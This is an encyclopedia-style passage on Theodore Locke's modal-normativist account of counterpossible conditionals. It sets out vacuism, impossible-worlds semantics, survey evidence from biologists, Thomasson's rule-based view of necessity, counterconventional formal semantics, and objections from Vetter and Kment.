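# Theodore Locke's Normativist Account of Counterpossible Conditionals

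## Counterpossibles and the normativist view of necessity

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, such as "if it had not snowed last night, the train would have been on time". Logicians write it A □→ B, where the antecedent, A, is the supposition and the consequent, B, is what would be the case under it. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" is one, provided that whales are mammals by nature and could not have been fish. The impossibility must be objective and of the strictest kind, which philosophers call metaphysical, and it does not depend on what people know. Everyone knows that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, so a conditional that begins "if thinking had never occurred" is an ordinary counterfactual, as Timothy Williamson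 notes in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*.

The standard theory, vacuism, holds that every counterpossible is true simply because its antecedent is impossible. Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false, and that true ones can be true for substantive reasons. In *Counterpossibles for modal normativists* (2021), Theodore Locke defends non-vacuism from an unusual starting point, modal normativism, which is Amie Thomasson's view that claims about what is necessary or possible convey rules for using words. Most non-vacuists rely on impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be. Locke wants the same results without treating such worlds as part of reality.

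### Why the standard theory makes every counterpossible true

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave the theory its classic forms. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A □→ B is true when B holds at all the closest possible worlds where A holds. Closeness is similarity to the actual world, and context largely settles which similarities count. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, recall Lewis's example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. If speakers hold the technology of that war fixed, Caesar would have used the atom bomb, but if they hold his own army fixed, he would have used catapults.

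Now let A be impossible. No possible world is a world where A holds, so there are no closest ones either. For A □→ B to be false, one of the closest A-worlds would have to be a world where B fails, and there is no such world. The conditional is therefore true, whatever B happens to be. Logicians treat "every unicorn is hornless" in the same way: it is true because no unicorn exists to be a counterexample. (Stalnaker's own version adds an "absurd world" at which every sentence is true, with the same outcome.)

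One might suspect a quirk in the notion of closeness. But Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, derives the result without mentioning worlds at all. Write □ for "necessarily", ¬ for "not", and A ⊃ B for the weak claim that either A is false or B is true. The derivation then takes three lines:

1. □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A □→ B)
2. □¬A ⊃ □(A ⊃ B)
3. □¬A ⊃ (A □→ B)

Line 1 is the principle that strict implication entails counterfactual implication, so if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. Line 2 is elementary modal logic. If A is necessarily false, then necessarily either A is false or B is true, since the first half always holds. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and it is vacuism. Nobody in this debate wants to give up line 2, so the non-vacuist has to reject line 1, which seems plausible until one considers impossible antecedents. Losing line 1 would be serious for Williamson, because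 he uses it to explain how people's everyday skill with counterfactuals lets them know what is metaphysically possible.

He also has a more general argument. Suppose the truth of A □→ B depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. A □→ A seems trivially true even when A is impossible, so all counterpossibles are true. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must say that possible worlds are too coarse to determine whether counterpossibles are true.

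Most people accept "if someone were to create a square circle, we would be amazed" and reject "if someone were to create a square circle, we would not be amazed", but vacuism makes both true.

This is awkward for vacuism, though some objections based on such cases are too hasty. Vacuists count "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true, and critics have objected that Andrew Wiles could then have greatly shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional. But as Williamson points out, a mathematician may use a claim in a proof only after establishing it, and this conditional is no easier to establish than the theorem. Vacuism is a thesis about truth, so it allows that some true conditionals are pointless or misleading to assert.

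The dispute matters for the philosophy of mathematics. Some philosophers who deny that numbers exist want to keep using mathematics as a useful fiction. They can do this by asking what the physical world would be like if numbers existed and the physical world were just as it is. But many of them think numbers could not exist, and if vacuism is correct, every answer to their question is then true.

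### Impossible worlds and the problem of ordering them

The usual remedy keeps the closest-worlds rule but drops the restriction to possible worlds. A □→ B is then true when B holds at the closest worlds, possible or not, where A holds. Someone creates a square circle at various impossible worlds, and the onlookers are amazed at the closest of them, so the two conditionals have different truth values, as they should.

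Berto and colleagues give a simple formal version. At a possible world the familiar logical rules apply, so that, for example, "A and B" is true there exactly when A and B are both true. At an impossible world these rules don't apply. The model assigns each sentence its truth value directly, so "A and B" may be true where A is false. For each sentence A, a relation picks out the worlds that are like a given world except that A holds there. This relation meets two conditions at possible worlds. First, A is true at every world it picks out, which guarantees A □→ A. Second, if A is already true at a world, that world is among those picked out, so B follows from A and A □→ B. In this setting, two worlds are enough to refute vacuism. Suppose the actual world is possible and the only other world is impossible, and that A, a contradiction, is true at the impossible world while B is false there.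 Then A □→ B is false at the actual world.

"Necessarily" still ranges over possible worlds only, so the ordinary logic of necessity survives. What fails is line 1 of Williamson's derivation.

Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he took other worlds to be as real and concrete as this one, and a concrete impossible world would be an impossibility that exists. According to Alexander Kocurek's survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, most metaphysicians instead think of worlds as abstract things, such as sets of sentences. A set can contain both "this is a circle" and "this is square" without anything actually being both.

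Ordering the worlds is harder. If every combination of sentences is a world, then there is an impossible world where someone creates a square circle and nobody is surprised. The theorist needs to explain why that world is further away than the one with the astonished crowd. Similarity is vague even among possible worlds, but there one can at least compare laws of nature and stretches of history. It is much less clear what makes one violation of mathematics smaller than another. Ordering the worlds by which counterpossibles seem true would not explain why those counterpossibles are true.

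One popular constraint is that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world, which guarantees that impossible worlds never interfere with ordinary counterfactuals. Even this constraint is contentious. Kocurek repeats an example from David Vander Laan in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that if the program were to print "Contradiction!", Peano arithmetic would be consistent sounds false. Yet its antecedent is possible, since the computer could malfunction, and its consequent is presumably a necessary truth, so the constraint makes the conditional true. People seem to hold fixed that the machine works properly and give up the assumption that arithmetic is consistent.

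The similarity approach also faces problems with ordinary counterfactuals, whose antecedents are possible. The closest-worlds rule implies that if A □→ B, B □→ A and A □→ C are all true, then B □→ C is true. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024) tested this pattern in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, and half of their participants judged in at least one scenario that the premises were true and the conclusion false. This result counts against the similarity approach for both vacuists and non-vacuists.

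### Williamson's defence and a reply

Williamson accepts that some counterpossibles seem false, and his main defence is to explain why they would seem false even if they were true. People assess a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent and asking whether the consequent holds under that supposition. He argues that they follow a rule of thumb when they do this. If they accept one of A □→ B and A □→ ¬B, they reject the other. The rule is reliable whenever A is possible, as it nearly always is in daily life, so people don't stop to check whether A is impossible.

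His worked example comes from Daniel Nolan. If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, would sick children in the mountains of South America have cared? We imagine Hobbes alone with his geometry and the children far away with troubles of their own, and we answer that they would not have cared. The rule of thumb then leads us to reject the claim that they would. The impossibility of squaring the circle plays no part in this reasoning. Williamson compares this to the way people resist "every unicorn is hornless" even after granting that there are no unicorns.

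Berto and colleagues object that the rule of thumb makes wrong predictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the same conditional with "it would not be raining", but someone who followed the rule would reject one of them. Williamson replies that people sometimes override their heuristics. It is harder for him to explain why "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and the same conditional with "it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. The rule leads people to reject one conditional only after they accept the other, and here they accept neither. The example is effective against the rule as stated, although a vacuist might say that people are merely declining to assert two conditionals for which they see no grounds, as they would with "if I had tossed the coin, it would have come up heads".

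The other half of the defence concerns mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, one can argue that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 (where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p) would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. But if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, since it is larger than p. It can't be both, so there is no largest prime. These conditionals are countermathematicals, counterpossibles whose antecedents deny a mathematical truth, and any good theory should make them true. But non-vacuists evaluate them at worlds where a mathematical truth is false, so they need to explain why the steps of the proof should still hold there.

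Berto and colleagues say that what people hold fixed depends on context. People engaged in a proof hold the rest of arithmetic fixed, just as people discussing Caesar may hold the weapons of 1950 fixed, but in other conversations they do not. Suppose someone is asked what 5 + 7 is and answers "11". It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would still have been wrong. Williamson argues that the opposite conditional, on which the answer would have been right, has equally good support. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more subtractions 0 would be 1, so someone with no right answers would have one right answer. Berto and colleagues point out that one can conclude that the answer was wrong by keeping only the question, the answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also needs the laws of subtraction, and it is doubtful that anyone who supposes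 that 5 + 7 is 13 means to keep those.

Williamson considers the appeal to context too easy, since one could use it to evade almost any valid argument. He adds that the proof about primes stays compelling even when its absurd conclusion gives hearers every reason to stop holding arithmetic fixed. This is a fair point about the proof, but it gives less support to the argument about 5 + 7, which very few people find compelling. The non-vacuist still needs to explain how a supposition and a context together determine what stays fixed.

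### A survey of biologists

Philosophers' own verdicts have supplied most of the evidence so far. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, asked 86 people with a background in biology, half of them with doctorates, about a model from ecology, the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of a population, r is its growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support. The equation treats N as a continuous quantity, so a rabbit population that satisfied it would sometimes contain fractions of a living rabbit. Many philosophers would call that metaphysically impossible. The survey explained metaphysical impossibility and asked participants for their own opinion. Of the 69 who answered, 35 said fractional rabbits are metaphysically possible, and 29 said they are impossible both metaphysically and by the laws of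 nature.

Participants then judged two conditionals about a rabbit population that satisfied the model's assumptions. Of 76 people, 51 (67 percent) called it true that the population would eventually equal K. For the claim that it would eventually go extinct, 54 answered "false", 14 "true" and 16 "I don't know". The paper's headline figure of 79 percent for "false" excludes the undecided; including them lowers it to 64 percent. Participants explained their answers by what the equation implies. Nobody who judged either conditional true gave the antecedent's impossibility as the reason.

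McLoone and colleagues attribute many of the 25 rejections of the claim about K to a slight misunderstanding of the model, such as the belief that the population approaches K without ever reaching it. But that belief is correct for a population that starts below K, so these participants were also reasoning from the mathematics, and more strictly than the survey's designers.

If people were tacit vacuists, those who thought fractional rabbits impossible should have judged the extinction claim differently from the rest. The study found no significant association between the two judgments (χ² = 2.21, p = 0.33). However, the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up, the sample was one of convenience, and the questions came in a fixed order. Still, the results fit poorly with vacuism as a description of how scientists reason.

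McLoone and colleagues allow that their participants may have used Williamson's rule of thumb, but they argue that a judgment resting on correct mathematical inference cannot be an error. They quote Williamson's own assurance that nothing in his view impugns such judgments. A vacuist can reply that the mathematics shows only that the population would not go extinct. Inferring that "it would go extinct" is false takes a further step, which Williamson says fails when the antecedent is impossible. The survey makes vacuism harder to accept, since vacuists must now say that working scientists are systematically mistaken, but no count of answers could refute it as a theory of truth.

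### Necessity as a matter of rules

Both sides so far have used worlds to explain what makes modal claims (claims about what is necessary or possible) true. In *Norms and Modality*, Thomasson thinks it is a mistake to look for truthmakers for these claims, meaning things in the world whose existence explains why a claim is true. For example, a lump of clay could survive being squashed, but the statue it composes could not. Yet the two share every physical property, so it is hard to see what in the clay could constitute this difference or how anyone could detect it. Lewis's other worlds do not help much, because nothing that happens in our world gives us access to them. Thomasson traces these difficulties to the assumption that the function of modal claims is to describe something.

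Rules of games suggest a different function for modal verbs. We can express a rule of checkers as a command, such as "Move only on the dark squares", or as a plain statement, such as "Black always moves first". Unlike commands, statements fit inside larger sentences, as in "if black always moves first, then red never moves first". But someone might mistake the plain statement for a report of how games have gone. Saying "the black player *must* move first" removes the ambiguity. Modal verbs can also grant permissions, as in "a player may skip a turn", which commands and plain statements don't do well.

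Thomasson holds that claims of metaphysical necessity have the same function for semantic rules, which are rules about when a word may or must be applied. In her example, a child asks whether Aunt Sophie is always going to be a bachelor, and the mother replies, "Bachelors must be men, dear." The mother is teaching the child to apply the word "bachelor" only to men, not reporting a discovery about bachelors. Sud, in *Modal Normativism on Semantic Rules*, gives a related example in which "Necessarily all bachelors are unmarried" conveys that one ought to apply "bachelor" only to things to which one applies "unmarried".

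The mother could have stated her rule in a metalanguage, a language for talking about words, by mentioning the word "bachelor". Instead, she used the word to talk about bachelors, so her reply is in the object language, the language people use to talk about things. People often use words this way. For example, a theatregoer who says "it wasn't good, it was spectacular" is talking about the performance and also showing which word fits it.

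On Thomasson's view, "bachelors must be men" conveys a rule of English and does not describe one, so the rule's existence is not what makes the claim true. This protects the view from an old objection. If the claim described the rules of English, it would be true because English speakers follow those rules. They might have followed others, so the supposed necessity would be contingent.

Thomasson uses a deflationary notion of truth to explain how a claim that does not describe anything can be true. On this notion, there is nothing more to the concept of truth than the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". "All bachelors are men" expresses a semantic rule in the object language. Under the rules for "necessarily", a speaker may add the word to any such sentence, which gives "necessarily, all bachelors are men". By the schema, it is then true that necessarily all bachelors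 are men. None of these steps requires a search for modal facts. One may also say that there is a fact that bachelors are necessarily men, but this only restates the modal claim and cannot explain it.

The necessity that water is H₂O is harder to explain, because chemists had to discover that water is H₂O and no dictionary rule settles it. Thomasson suggests that some semantic rules make a word's application depend on empirical facts. Roughly, the rule is to apply "water" to whatever has the same make-up as this stuff here, and chemists find out what that make-up is.

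Modal claims embedded in conditionals complicate the normativist view. A speaker who says "if bachelors must be men, then Sophie is not one" lays down no rule in the "if" clause, so a theory that equated the meaning of a modal claim with its rule-conveying function could not explain what that clause means. Thomasson therefore separates function from meaning. A critical reviewer of her 2020 book *Norms and Necessity*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that, given this separation, believers in substantial modal facts can accept all she says about function and keep their metaphysics as a theory of meaning. The reply has some force. It means that Thomasson must rely on her deflationary treatment of truth, rather than the comparison with games, to rule out truthmakers.

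### A supposition that breaks the rules

A normativist could be a vacuist, since the view that necessity claims convey rules is compatible with vacuism. But the normativist would then face the problems raised by the square circle and biologist examples, and would lose a tool that metaphysicians constantly use to ask what would follow if a rival theory were true.

The non-vacuist alternative faces a problem even if we grant that languages have semantic rules of the required kind. The conditional "if some bachelor were a woman, she would be unmarried" sounds true, and it sounds false if "unmarried" is changed to "married". Yet the antecedent applies "bachelor" to a woman, which is what the mother told her child not to do. In checkers, a player who moves onto a light square has either cheated or begun another game. It is not obvious why a supposition that breaks the rules for its own words should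 be any different, or why anything in particular should follow from it.

The normativist can't explain what makes a counterpossible about a female bachelor true by appealing to an impossible world where a woman is a bachelor without bringing back the truthmakers that normativism was meant to avoid. The normativist also can't say that the speaker is supposing English to be different. English could have been different, so the conditional would then be an ordinary counterfactual, and it would usually have the wrong consequences. For example, if people had applied the word "fish" to whales, whales would still have behaved exactly as they do, whereas if whales *were* fish, they would presumably have gills.

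Deflationary truth does not help here either. It lets a speaker move from "if whales were fish, they would have gills" to the claim that this conditional is true, and back, but it does not settle whether to accept the conditional. Locke answers that such a supposition calls for a tacit change in the rules for some of its words while the speaker goes on talking about whales.

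## Locke's account of impossible suppositions as changes in rules

Locke teaches philosophy at the University of Massachusetts Boston. His paper takes modal normativism for granted and asks what a normativist should say about counterpossibles. His answer has four steps:

1. A claim of metaphysical necessity conveys actual semantic rules. "Bachelors must be men" conveys a rule for "bachelor".
2. An impossible supposition uses words in a way their actual rules forbid. Someone who takes the supposition seriously tacitly changes the rules so that they permit the description.
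3. An impossible world is similar to the actual world to the extent that describing it takes only small changes in the rules.
4. A counterpossible is true if its consequent holds once the rules have changed just as much as the antecedent demands. Otherwise it is false.

In the third step, Locke answers the problem of ordering impossible worlds. He replaces the question of which worlds are closest with a question about words, which competent speakers can answer.

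### A statue that survives flattening

The simplest cases concern persistence conditions, the conditions under which a thing continues to exist. One example is the claim that Michelangelo's David could not survive a drastic change in shape. *Modal Normativism*, a research project description on researchportal.be, explains that for a normativist this claim conveys the rule that one ought not to keep applying the name "David" after such a change.

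Locke's own case of this kind concerns something called Cassius. Povich, in *A Conventionalist Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, sets out Locke's reasoning with a statue called Goliath. Compare two conditionals:

(a) If Goliath were to survive being flattened, it would be an abstract object.

(b) If Goliath were to survive being flattened, it would still be a concrete object.

A concrete object has a place in space and time, while an abstract object, such as a number, does not. At least two rules govern the name "Goliath". One restricts it to concrete objects, and the other forbids using it once the statue is flat. The antecedent of (a) conflicts with the second rule, so anyone who goes along with the supposition has to relax that rule. The supposition gives no reason to relax the first, so under the changed rules "Goliath" applies to a flattened, concrete object. Locke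 concludes that (a) is false and, by the same reasoning, that (b) is true, whereas both are true according to vacuism.

The antecedent doesn't always determine which rule should change. Locke notes that one could change the rule for "survives" instead, and says he concentrates on the name for simplicity. The choice makes no difference to (a) and (b), but it does to other conditionals. Suppose a second statue stands next to Goliath, and someone says that if Goliath were to survive being flattened, the second statue would survive it too. This conditional is true if the new rule for "survives" is that a thing survives whenever its matter does, but false if only the rule for the name "Goliath" changes. Povich describes the change as one in the rules for statue names generally, which would also make the conditional true.

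Making an exception for one statue affects only a single name but makes the rules less uniform, and it is not obvious how to weigh these considerations when deciding which change is smallest. Context can help. A metaphysician who maintains that a statue is nothing more than a lump of clay means this about all statues, so hearers who follow the supposition should change the rules for all of them.

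Rules also leave many questions to ordinary facts. Locke assumes for the sake of discussion that living things have their biological origins essentially. Suppose, to use an example that is not his, that Queen Victoria could not have had different parents. It still seems true that if she had been the child of two Scottish shepherds, she would not have inherited the British throne. The antecedent requires speakers to relax the rule that ties the name "Victoria" to a person with certain parents, but no rule for using her name settles who inherits the throne. That depends on the law of succession, which speakers hold fixed as they would for an ordinary counterfactual. Similarly, no rule of English requires onlookers to be amazed by a square circle. An amazed crowd is the more natural outcome because of what speakers ordinarily know about people. The size of the change in rules can therefore be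 only part of what makes one impossible world closer than another.

### Why the conditional is about the statue

Like the conditional about whales and fish, (a) is not about what would happen if people used a word differently. Even if English speakers had kept saying "Goliath" after the flattening, the statue would have ceased to exist.

On Locke's account, the speaker follows different rules herself while she describes the situation, rather than supposing that other people follow them. She uses the name throughout and never mentions it, so she is talking about the statue. Locke mentions words only to explain his theory. Ordinary speakers need not be able to state the rules they are changing, and he allows that some may be impossible to state.

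But if semantic rules determine what a word means, changing them might seem to change the subject. Someone who starts to apply "bachelor" to all unmarried people has arguably given the word another meaning. Locke replies that small and relevant changes do not produce a radically different expression or completely change the subject. He cites Jared Warren's notion of semantic counterparts, which are expressions with closely related but not identical meanings. This lets meanings differ by degrees, whereas a simpler theory would treat them only as the same or different.

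The reply fits how philosophers argue. If normativists are right about the rules for "statue", a philosopher who claims that statues survive flattening is breaking one. Her opponents do not normally conclude that she has failed to learn English. They can suppose that she is right and work out what would follow. Locke describes this as a way of misusing language, in a suitable context, without being rebuked.

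Games offer some independent support. In *Game Counterpossibles*, Morales Carbonell discusses a chess problem in which white can win in one move only by promoting a pawn to a black knight. The present rules require the new piece to be the pawn's colour, but a rulebook that Wilhelm Steinitz published in 1889 listed the pieces a player could choose without stating that restriction. The conditional "if white were to promote the pawn to a black knight, white would win in one move" seems true, and the position of the pieces explains why. Chess itself also changed when the restriction was introduced, and it would be odd to say that a new game replaced it. Yet Morales Carbonell argues that the restriction is a constitutive rule, not merely a regulation for players, because it helps to define which positions can occur in chess.

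The example shows that a practice can keep its identity when a constitutive rule changes, but it gives no general measure of how much change is too much. Morales Carbonell holds that this depends on context and that people can revise the standard. He also explains counterpossibles much as Locke does, but without holding that modal claims in general convey rules. So even if small changes in rules explain counterpossibles well, this is little evidence for modal normativism.

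### Truth without truthmakers

Locke holds that counterpossibles are true or false but have no truthmakers. The changed rules determine whether to accept a given counterpossible, a question that deflationary truth leaves open. A speaker accepts (b) because "concrete object" still applies to Goliath after the smallest change to the rules that the supposition requires.

One might object that the rules of English have now become truthmakers, since they are part of the world and seem to explain why (a) is false. Locke can reply as Thomasson does about necessity. The rules guide speakers in assessing the conditional, but the conditional does not describe them. They explain why speakers are right to reject (a), but they do not make it the case that Goliath would be concrete. This reply depends on distinguishing why people should accept a claim from why things are as the claim says. Normativists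 already need this distinction for necessity, so counterpossibles add no new burden, but a critic who rejects the distinction for necessity will also reject it for counterpossibles.

The account is also meant to explain how people know counterpossibles. They need to understand the relevant words, reason about changes in their use, and know some ordinary facts. They do not need special access to impossible worlds. Locke (2020), in *Metaphysical Explanations for Modal Normativists*, extends this approach to claims about metaphysical explanation. In the earlier paper, his example is a ball that is coloured in virtue of being blue but not in virtue of being round. For him, this claim conveys that the correct use of "coloured" does not depend on shape. Philosophers often use counterpossibles to test such explanations, so he has reason to treat both the same way.

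Locke grants that counterpossibles about God are harder to assess in this way, since neither conceptual analysis nor straightforward empirical inquiry obviously settles what God is like or whether God exists. People may also disagree about what the rules for using a word should be, a dispute philosophers call a metalinguistic negotiation. According to Morales Carbonell, Locke adopts Thomasson's view that such negotiations can have consequences beyond language, which leaves room for arguments for new rules. Morales Carbonell doubts that conceptual analysis can settle these disputes permanently, because the standards for using a word may depend on a local context that later changes.

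### A formal version with two things that can shift

Locke notes an affinity between his view and work by Iris Einheuser. *Counterconventional Conditionals* (2006) starts from an objection to the view that human conventions determine what objects there are. That view seems to imply that if our conventions had been suitably different, there would have been no mountains in Africa. This sounds absurd, since changing how we talk can't remove a mountain.

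Einheuser distinguishes two ways of reading a counterfactual. On the countersubstratum reading, speakers keep their conventions and imagine that the rest of reality (the "substratum") is different. On the counterconventional reading, they hold the substratum fixed and imagine different conventions for describing it. The conditional about Africa is absurd on the first reading but may be true on the second, where it does not imply that language affects geography.

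Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, illustrate the distinction with Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must be much more massive than anything else in its orbital neighbourhood, which excluded Pluto. A defender of the decision might say, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris, Haumea and Makemake would be planets too." The speaker means that a definition of "planet" loose enough to include Pluto would also include the others, which is true. The sentence would be false if it meant that clearing Pluto's orbit would also clear theirs.

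Other everyday sentences also shift conventions. "Pluto used to be a planet, but it isn't any more" is true on its natural reading, although Pluto's orbit has not changed. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) use such expressions in *Against Conventional Wisdom* to argue that speakers do not always evaluate truth by their actual conventions. If they are right, Locke does not need to invent a special mechanism for counterpossibles.

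To make this precise, Kocurek and Jerzak evaluate each sentence at a pair (w, c), where w is a possible world and c is an interpretation. The interpretation assigns to each simple sentence the set of possible worlds where it is true, so a simple sentence p is true at (w, c) when w belongs to the set that c assigns to p. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual. "Necessarily A" is true at (w, c) when A is true at (v, c) for every possible world v, so "necessarily" changes the world and keeps the interpretation. Counterfactuals can change both:

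A □→ B is true at (w, c) if and only if B is true at every pair (v, d) in f(|A|, w, c).

Here |A| is the set of all pairs at which A is true, and f is a function that selects the closest of them to (w, c).

The statue example needs only one possible world, w, in which someone has flattened Goliath. Let p be "Goliath survives being flattened" and q be "Goliath is an abstract object". The actual interpretation c assigns no worlds to p, so p is impossible. A second interpretation d assigns w to p and no worlds to q. If (w, d) is the closest pair at which p is true, then p □→ q is false at (w, c), because q is false at (w, d). But □(p ⊃ q) is true at (w, c), because p is false at every world under c. Line 1 of Williamson's derivation of vacuism therefore fails in a model with no impossible worlds.

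Locke's semantics has another advantage over the impossible-worlds model of Berto and colleagues. The logical words keep their usual meanings at every pair, so whatever follows logically from the consequent of a true conditional also holds under the same supposition. For example, if Goliath would be flat and concrete, then Goliath would be flat. In the impossible-worlds model, by contrast, "A and B" can be true at an impossible world where A is false.

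Many conditionals require a change of world as well as of interpretation. Kocurek and Jerzak give the example that if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would struggle to keep up with so many planets. There are more planets under a looser definition, but astronomers in the actual world are not struggling, so the conditional must also concern a different world.

Their example about water is harder for Locke. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" seems false, because hydrogen peroxide is toxic. But if speakers merely changed the rule for "water" so that it applied to hydrogen peroxide, the seas would stay as they are and life would go on as usual, so the conditional would come out true. For it to come out false, we need a world with hydrogen peroxide in its seas and an interpretation under which that liquid counts as water. Kocurek and Jerzak remark that the judgment does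 not seem to rely on any shift in the meaning of "water". The normativist can explain this using Thomasson's suggestion that "water" applies to whatever has the same make-up as the stuff around here. Speakers can keep most of this rule and let "the stuff around here" be the liquid in the imagined seas, a change so slight that they would hardly notice it.

On this approach, vacuists are right about the reading on which speakers hold the actual interpretation fixed. No pair with that interpretation makes an impossible antecedent true, so every counterpossible is vacuously true. Counterpossibles can be false only when the interpretation shifts. Kocurek and Jerzak show that speakers can make the vacuist reading explicit by adding a clause to the antecedent that names the current interpretation.

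Their semantics gives an exact truth clause, which Locke does not, but it leaves the choice of the closest pairs to context. Locke's idea that the rules should change as little as possible could constrain f, but this would require more information than the interpretations contain. An interpretation records where sentences are true but not the rules that produce this result. Two different sets of rules could yield the same interpretation, so c and d do not always determine how far the rules have changed.

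Kocurek and Jerzak also differ from Locke on meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that logicians who deny a law of classical logic merely change the subject. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept the law that every statement is either true or not true. Kocurek and Jerzak agree with Quine that intuitionists and classical logicians mean different things by "not" and "or", but they do not think this makes the dispute empty, because they think it is about which meanings to adopt. Locke instead tries to keep the subject the same by keeping the change in rules small.

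They then extend the method to logic itself. In the version above, the meanings of the logical words are fixed, so no interpretation makes "France is both a monarchy and not a monarchy" true, and conditionals that begin with such contradictions remain vacuous. The extended version also lets interpretations vary the meanings of "not", "and" and "or". For example, "If intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would be either true or not ..." is false if speakers adopt the intuitionist's meanings and true if they keep the classical ones. The continuum hypothesis is a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute.

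### How a normativist can talk about worlds

The truth clause quantifies over possible worlds, and Locke's third step compares worlds for similarity. A normativist who denies that modal claims describe other worlds needs to explain why both are acceptable.

Locke addresses the first point in *Modal Normativism and Metasemantics* (2023). A semantic theory states what sentences mean, while metasemantics explains why they have those meanings. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Locke places normativism in metasemantics and argues that normativists can then wholeheartedly accept possible-worlds semantics. A normativist could thus use Kocurek and Jerzak's clause to state what a counterpossible means, and rules of use to explain why it means that. The Notre Dame reviewer of Thomasson's book had argued that believers in modal facts could accept Thomasson's account of function and keep their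 own theory of meaning. Conversely, Locke's normativist adopts the standard semantics without the metaphysics.

In *Modal Normativism and Modal Representationalism* (2025), Locke discusses the assumption that literal talk of possible worlds and their similarity commits speakers to a substantive realism about worlds. A normativist might treat "there is a possible world where donkeys talk" as another way of saying that donkeys could talk, and explain the second claim by the rules for "donkey" and "talk". The normativist would likewise need to explain claims about similarity between impossible worlds by changes in rules. The third step would be circular if the normativist had to know how similar the worlds were before deciding which change in the rules was smallest.

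## Rival accounts, objections and the case of mathematics

Locke also argues for his account by raising problems for two alternatives. Barbara Vetter holds that counterpossibles that seem non-vacuous concern how we represent things, while realists hold that counterpossibles describe impossible worlds or other metaphysical facts. Both can reply to him, and several critics reject the normativism he starts from.

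### A triangle in an oven

Vetter, a dispositionalist, explains what is possible by the dispositions of things, such as a glass's disposition to break when struck. On this approach, a counterpossible that was true for substantive reasons would require a disposition to respond to impossible circumstances. Vetter (2016) argues in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* that there are no such dispositions.

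Vetter's argument uses two names for the planet Venus, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Suppose that Hari, an astronomer with no interest in logic, is disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus. It sounds false that he is disposed to make a great discovery if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus, yet the second claim only replaces one name for Venus with the other. Philosophers call a sentence referentially opaque when such a replacement can change its truth value. According to Vetter, claims about dispositions are not opaque. For example, if a key is disposed to open a door called Dora, and the door is also called Doris, then the key is disposed to open Doris.

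Vetter then uses opacity to explain why some counterpossibles seem non-vacuous. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is epistemic, since it relies on our knowledge that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is circumstantial, because its truth would require something like a second gunman. She argues that counterpossibles which seem non-vacuous are opaque, and must therefore be epistemic. On her view, the circumstantial ones, which matter to metaphysics, remain vacuous.

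Locke's counterexample, as Morales Carbonell reports it, is that if a steel Penrose triangle were placed in an oven at 4,000°F, it would melt. A Penrose triangle is a figure that no one can build, though one can draw it, because its three straight beams form a closed loop and each meets the next at a right angle. The steel triangle would melt because it is steel, and what anyone knows about it seems irrelevant.

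This conditional alone does not refute Vetter, since vacuists also count it as true. Locke needs the contrast with "it would stay solid", which seems false for the same reason. Neither conditional contains a name, so Vetter cannot show that they are opaque by exchanging names. She considers a similar move about dispositions, where an opponent gives up the examples with names and keeps the rest. She calls it ad hoc because the intuitions are equally strong in both cases. This gives us some reason to distrust our intuition about the triangle, but not to think that it concerns our knowledge. Dohrn (2021) adds in *Are Counterpossibles Epistemic?* that such intuitions tend to survive even when we clear-headedly intend the metaphysical reading.

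A better reply for Vetter is that Locke's own account makes some counterpossibles opaque. To suppose that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, speakers have to change the rules for two names, and the result may depend on which name appears where. She could say that this is what she meant by a conditional that depends on representations. Locke would answer that the rules guide speakers in assessing the conditional, but that it is still about a planet. So they agree that wording can affect how speakers assess the conditional, but disagree about whether this changes what it is about.

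### How realists could know what they claim to know

Locke asks realists how anyone could find out the facts they posit. Some realists posit facts about impossible worlds, and others posit facts about grounding, the non-causal dependence of one thing on another.

Realists who think of worlds as sets of sentences can easily answer part of this objection, because knowing that a set contains a certain sentence is no harder than knowing other facts about sets. They still have to say which worlds are closest, but Locke likewise has to say which changes in rules are smallest, and neither has a general method. The objection is more serious for realists about grounding and essence, who think they are describing how reality is structured.

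Kment (2024) defends realism about essences in *Necessity and linguistic rules*, where the essence of something is what it is to be that thing. He argues that we know essences by inference to the best explanation. Suppose Goldie, a statue, consists of atoms with 79 protons. This explains why Goldie is golden only if we add that to be golden is to consist of such atoms. Kment takes the added claim to state an essence, so any evidence for the explanation is also evidence for that claim.

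In *Norms and Necessity*, a set of replies to critics that shares its title with her 2020 book, Thomasson (2023) accepts the explanation but treats the added claim as a definition. Scientists need definitions to state a theory and derive predictions from it, so on her view a successful prediction confirms the theory but not the definitions. She allows that scientists may discover that one definition serves their purposes better than another.

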